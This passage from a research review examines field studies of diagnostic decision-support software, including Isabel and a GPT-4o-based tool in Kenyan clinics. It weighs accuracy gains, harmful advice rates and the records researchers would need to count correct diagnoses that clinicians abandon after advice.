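One study came close to real practice by using actors as patients. Researchers at King's College London built the early list of suggestions from the British and Greek trials into the electronic records system that 34 London GPs already used. Each GP saw six actors with the usual system and, on a later day, six others with the suggestions added. A list of 16 to 22 possible diagnoses appeared as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit, and its order changed as the GP entered symptoms.

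The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58% with it. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.41 times as high with the list (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). The gain was at least as large as the six percentage points in the British vignette trial, so the list seems to help in face-to-face consultations too.

Practice may have contributed to the gain, because the GPs always used the tool in their second session. The researchers found no significant improvement within either session, but the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis rose by about 10% with each successive patient. If that trend was real and continued from one session to the next, it could explain the whole gain.

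The study measured only the average effect. Each GP saw different patients with and without the tool, so we can't tell which diagnoses the list changed. Two academic GPs and two commercial programs had produced the suggestions for these 12 patients in advance, and a third GP had checked them, so the lists were more carefully prepared than those a working program would give.

In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017) interviewed the same GPs. Twenty-five of the 34 thought the tool had helped with at least some patients. Sixteen said it had prompted them to ask useful questions, such as whether there was blood in the patient's stool. This supports the idea that early lists work by changing what doctors ask, although doctors' accounts of their own thinking are weak evidence.

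Half of the GPs said the tool changed how they ran a consultation. Most normally made their notes after the patient had left, but the list could only update if they entered symptoms during the conversation. The actors remarked that the GP was looking at the computer in 15% of consultations with the tool and 3% without it, though their satisfaction scores did not differ. Thirteen GPs felt that the tool slowed them down. Their consultations averaged about 15.5 minutes with it and 13.5 without, but the difference across all the GPs was not significant. A GP with ten-minute appointments might stop using such a tool.

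### Isabel in children's units

*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) describes a study of Isabel with real patients in four British paediatric units between December 2002 and April 2003. Junior doctors decided when they needed the program. They tried to open it for 595 of 6,903 eligible children (8.6%), but slow connections and a shortage of computers often stopped them. They recorded their decisions both before and after seeing Isabel's suggestions for only 125 children, fewer than 2% of those eligible. The researchers obtained medical records for 104 cases.

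In 47 of those 104 cases (45%), the doctor at first left out a diagnosis that a panel of consultants considered unsafe to omit. After the doctors saw Isabel's suggestions, the number fell to 34 (33%). On simulated cases, the equivalent share had fallen only from about 46% to 42%. Isabel may have helped more in the clinic because the doctors chose cases in which they felt unsure.

Doctors added the child's eventual diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases (2.9%), whereas participants in the simulation added the most likely diagnosis in 7.2% of cases. The researchers may have missed some gains, because many of the children had no discharge diagnosis on record.

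This study did look for losses, and the doctors deleted no diagnosis that the panel considered significant. As in the simulation, however, they could add a suggestion without removing anything. The doctor's first list already contained every diagnosis the panel wanted in only 57 cases, and finding no losses in so small a sample is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 5%.

There was no comparison group, but every diagnosis the doctors added was among Isabel's suggestions. They spent a median of only 1 minute 38 seconds on the advice. In five other cases, Isabel suggested an important diagnosis that the doctor had missed, and the doctor ignored it. The doctors' ratings of Isabel's usefulness correlated only weakly with the improvement in their answers (0.28).

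### Isabel in Swiss emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a later version of Isabel. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without the program. The 1,204 patients were adults with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes. During the Isabel periods, resident physicians had to enter the findings into the program soon after examining the patient, and nurses reminded those who forgot.

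The main outcome was any sign that the diagnosis might have been poor: death or unscheduled medical care within 14 days, an unexpected move to intensive care, or a diagnosis that had changed by follow-up. At least one of these occurred in 18% of patients both with and without Isabel (odds ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

This is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. More patients met it because they sought unscheduled care (135) than because their diagnosis changed (101), and a patient with correctly diagnosed gallstones may return because the pain is worse. Emergency consultants reviewed a sample of patients with at least one warning sign and found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54%.

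Changed diagnoses are closer to what vignettes measure. The diagnosis changed for 7.4% of patients with Isabel and 9.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.47 to 1.13). On simulated cases, Isabel's users had added the most likely diagnosis in 54 of the 244 episodes in which they had first missed it (22%), and had never dropped it when they already had it. If the Swiss residents had corrected 22% of their errors and made no new ones, changed diagnoses would have fallen from 9.4% to 7.3%. The observed 7.4% is very close to that, but the result is also compatible with no effect. Hautz and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a drop of five percentage points in the main outcome, so it could easily miss a change of two points.

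The suggestions may have had little influence. With Isabel, 79% of patients left the emergency department with a single diagnosis on record, compared with 78% without it. In the simulation, by contrast, lists grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7. The comparison with the simulation is imperfect because the Swiss physicians recorded their diagnoses after test results had narrowed the possibilities.

Hautz and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine use of such programs in acute care. They point out that an emergency consultant discussed every patient with the resident, which may have left fewer mistakes for Isabel to correct. They also cite two earlier randomised trials that found no significant improvement in diagnosis. One, in Belgium, studied software that suggested laboratory tests, and the other studied a general decision-support program for outpatients.

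The Swiss trial measured only the average effect on diagnoses. The software logged every list Isabel displayed, and the follow-up supplied a later diagnosis, but the trial did not require residents to record a diagnosis before consulting the program. We therefore cannot tell from the published results whether any of the 41 patients in the Isabel group whose diagnosis changed had a physician who was right before reading the list.

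### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on language models with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes. The current version does this automatically as the clinician completes each part of the record, then shows a green tick, a yellow warning they can open, or a red alert they must acknowledge.

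*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it.

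Language models had a larger effect in some of the vignette studies than in Kenya. Errors fell by 40% when Chanda's physicians used CORA, and by about a third with GPT-5 in the nephrology trial, but Goh's physicians gained almost nothing. The Kenyan result lies within that range, so it doesn't contradict the vignette studies or show which of them is a good guide to results with patients.

The ratings also depend on what clinicians wrote down. The tool prompted them to record more of the patient's history, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). Among patients who answered a call eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically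 significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and helped to analyse the results.

Penda encouraged clinicians to respond to the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell to 20% in the group with the tool. This may explain why the benefit grew after the first month. But a clinician under pressure to clear red alerts may give up a correct decision when the alert is wrong. Korom and colleagues did not report how often this happened. They found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the advice had actively caused harm, but such reports would miss an error that nobody noticed.

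Green ticks carry a risk too. The raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, or would have been if the clinician could see it. A clinician who takes the tick as confirmation could stop looking for other diagnoses. This would be an error of omission, and researchers would miss it if they studied only red alerts.

### The randomised trial of 2026

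Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a stricter trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

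Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. About 98% of patients in each group did well, so even a large improvement in diagnosis would leave most outcomes unchanged.

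When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). Yet clinicians with the tool were not detectably more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. Some of the improvement in the ratings may therefore reflect better notes rather than better diagnoses.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Only 42 alerts were rated unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of these decisions involved advice that was neutral or better. In most of them, the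 clinician had presumably ignored good advice or followed it only partly. Physicians in the vignette studies by Chanda and Bentegeac likewise made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

### How often did clinicians follow harmful advice?

Among field studies, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring losses with a language model. It reviewed an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened by pressing a button, using a sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Kenyan physicians read the notes the clinician wrote before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes.

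In one visit, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The model flagged blood results that suggested iron-deficiency anaemia, and the clinician added that diagnosis, a change resembling a positive consultation. In another, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, or 58% altogether. In 118 visits, the tool led clinicians to reduce a risk already present in their notes. The researchers give this as 22% of the cases with beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

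That comparison is probably misleading. When the researchers re-examined the advice they had classed as a major safety concern, much of it involved a judgement call, and most of it failed to flag a mistake already in the notes. Clinicians could therefore count as having adopted harmful advice without changing anything, but they had to change something to count as having adopted helpful advice. In 62% of visits, they made no changes in response to the tool. Reluctance to edit the notes would produce the same pattern even if clinicians judged the advice correctly.

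The 58% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 35% of correct answers that Chanda's physicians gave up after wrong advice. It also covers more than diagnosis, since the most common harmful advice concerned medication and only 17 of the 115 responses contained an incorrect diagnosis. The reviewers had no later diagnosis to check the clinician or the model against, and the study had no comparison group. The study is good evidence that clinicians sometimes let harmful advice stand in real consultations, but it does not provide a retention rate.

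### Why the average cannot settle the question

A neutral or positive average result in a clinic does not show how many correct diagnoses clinicians abandoned. The study by Korom and colleagues found about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, which could mean that clinicians corrected 60 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 5 correct ones, or corrected 120 and abandoned 65. A good average may also mean only that the advice was seldom wrong. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the vignette finding that clinicians often follow wrong advice.

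The trial's average result can still rule out very large losses of correct diagnoses. If a changed diagnosis means that the first one was wrong, and the Swiss residents had corrected 19.8% of their misses and lost 15.3% of their correct diagnoses, as happened with QMR and Iliad, the share of changed diagnoses would have risen from 9% to about 21%. The trial's results exclude an increase that large, so the residents must have lost a much smaller share of their correct diagnoses overall. They could still have abandoned correct diagnoses on the few occasions when Isabel's list was seriously misleading.

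### What a field study has to record

To count losses, researchers need the clinician's diagnoses before and after the advice, the advice itself, and a later diagnosis that shows which of these were correct. The table lists which of the four each study had.

| Study | Diagnosis before advice | Advice | Later or known diagnosis | Lost diagnoses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPs with actors** | No | Yes | Known in advance | No |
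| **Isabel, children's units** | Yes | Yes | For some patients | Yes, none found |
| **Isabel, Swiss trial** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **AI Consult, Korom and colleagues** | In the software's logs | Yes | No | No |
| **AI Consult, 2026 trial** | In the logs, AI group only | Yes | No, only treatment failure | No |
| **AI Consult, safety review** | In the notes | Yes | No | No, only harmful advice |

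Researchers need to record the clinician's first diagnosis before the tool gives any advice. AI Consult comments on the patient's history and tests before the clinician reaches the diagnosis, so the first diagnosis in its logs may already reflect earlier suggestions. Researchers could withhold all advice until the clinician enters a provisional diagnosis, but this takes time, and the junior doctors in the Isabel study complained about having to record their decisions first.

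The record of the advice should include the exact text and whether the clinician opened it. Otherwise, a clinician who never read a wrong suggestion would seem to have resisted it.

The later diagnosis is the hardest part to establish, because many patients recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. The most common discharge diagnosis in the Isabel study was a non-specific viral infection. Studies that rely on changed diagnoses, as the Swiss trial did, can also miss wrong diagnoses. Suppose a program persuades a physician to replace a correct diagnosis of endocarditis with myeloma, and no other doctor questions this within 14 days. The diagnosis has not changed since the patient left, so the study would count myeloma as correct and miss the kind of loss it was looking for. Researchers could reduce this problem by having specialists who have not seen the advice re-examine a random sample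 of patients.

A comparison group matters too, because clinicians also revise their diagnoses when test results arrive. In Korom and colleagues' study, the tool also ran for clinicians who could not see its output, and it recorded the advice it would have shown them. Researchers could use such records to find patients for whom the hidden advice was wrong and count how often their clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis without having seen that advice.

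A network of Penda's size could supply enough cases quickly. At the rate found in the 2026 trial, researchers would need about 1,200 red alerts to find 50 unsafe ones. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, and even near the end of Korom and colleagues' study, about 35% of visits by clinicians with the tool began with a red alert. Collecting 1,200 would therefore take less than a week. Only some of the 50 unsafe alerts would contradict a correct diagnosis, so the study would have to run longer. Establishing what each patient actually had would be most of the work.
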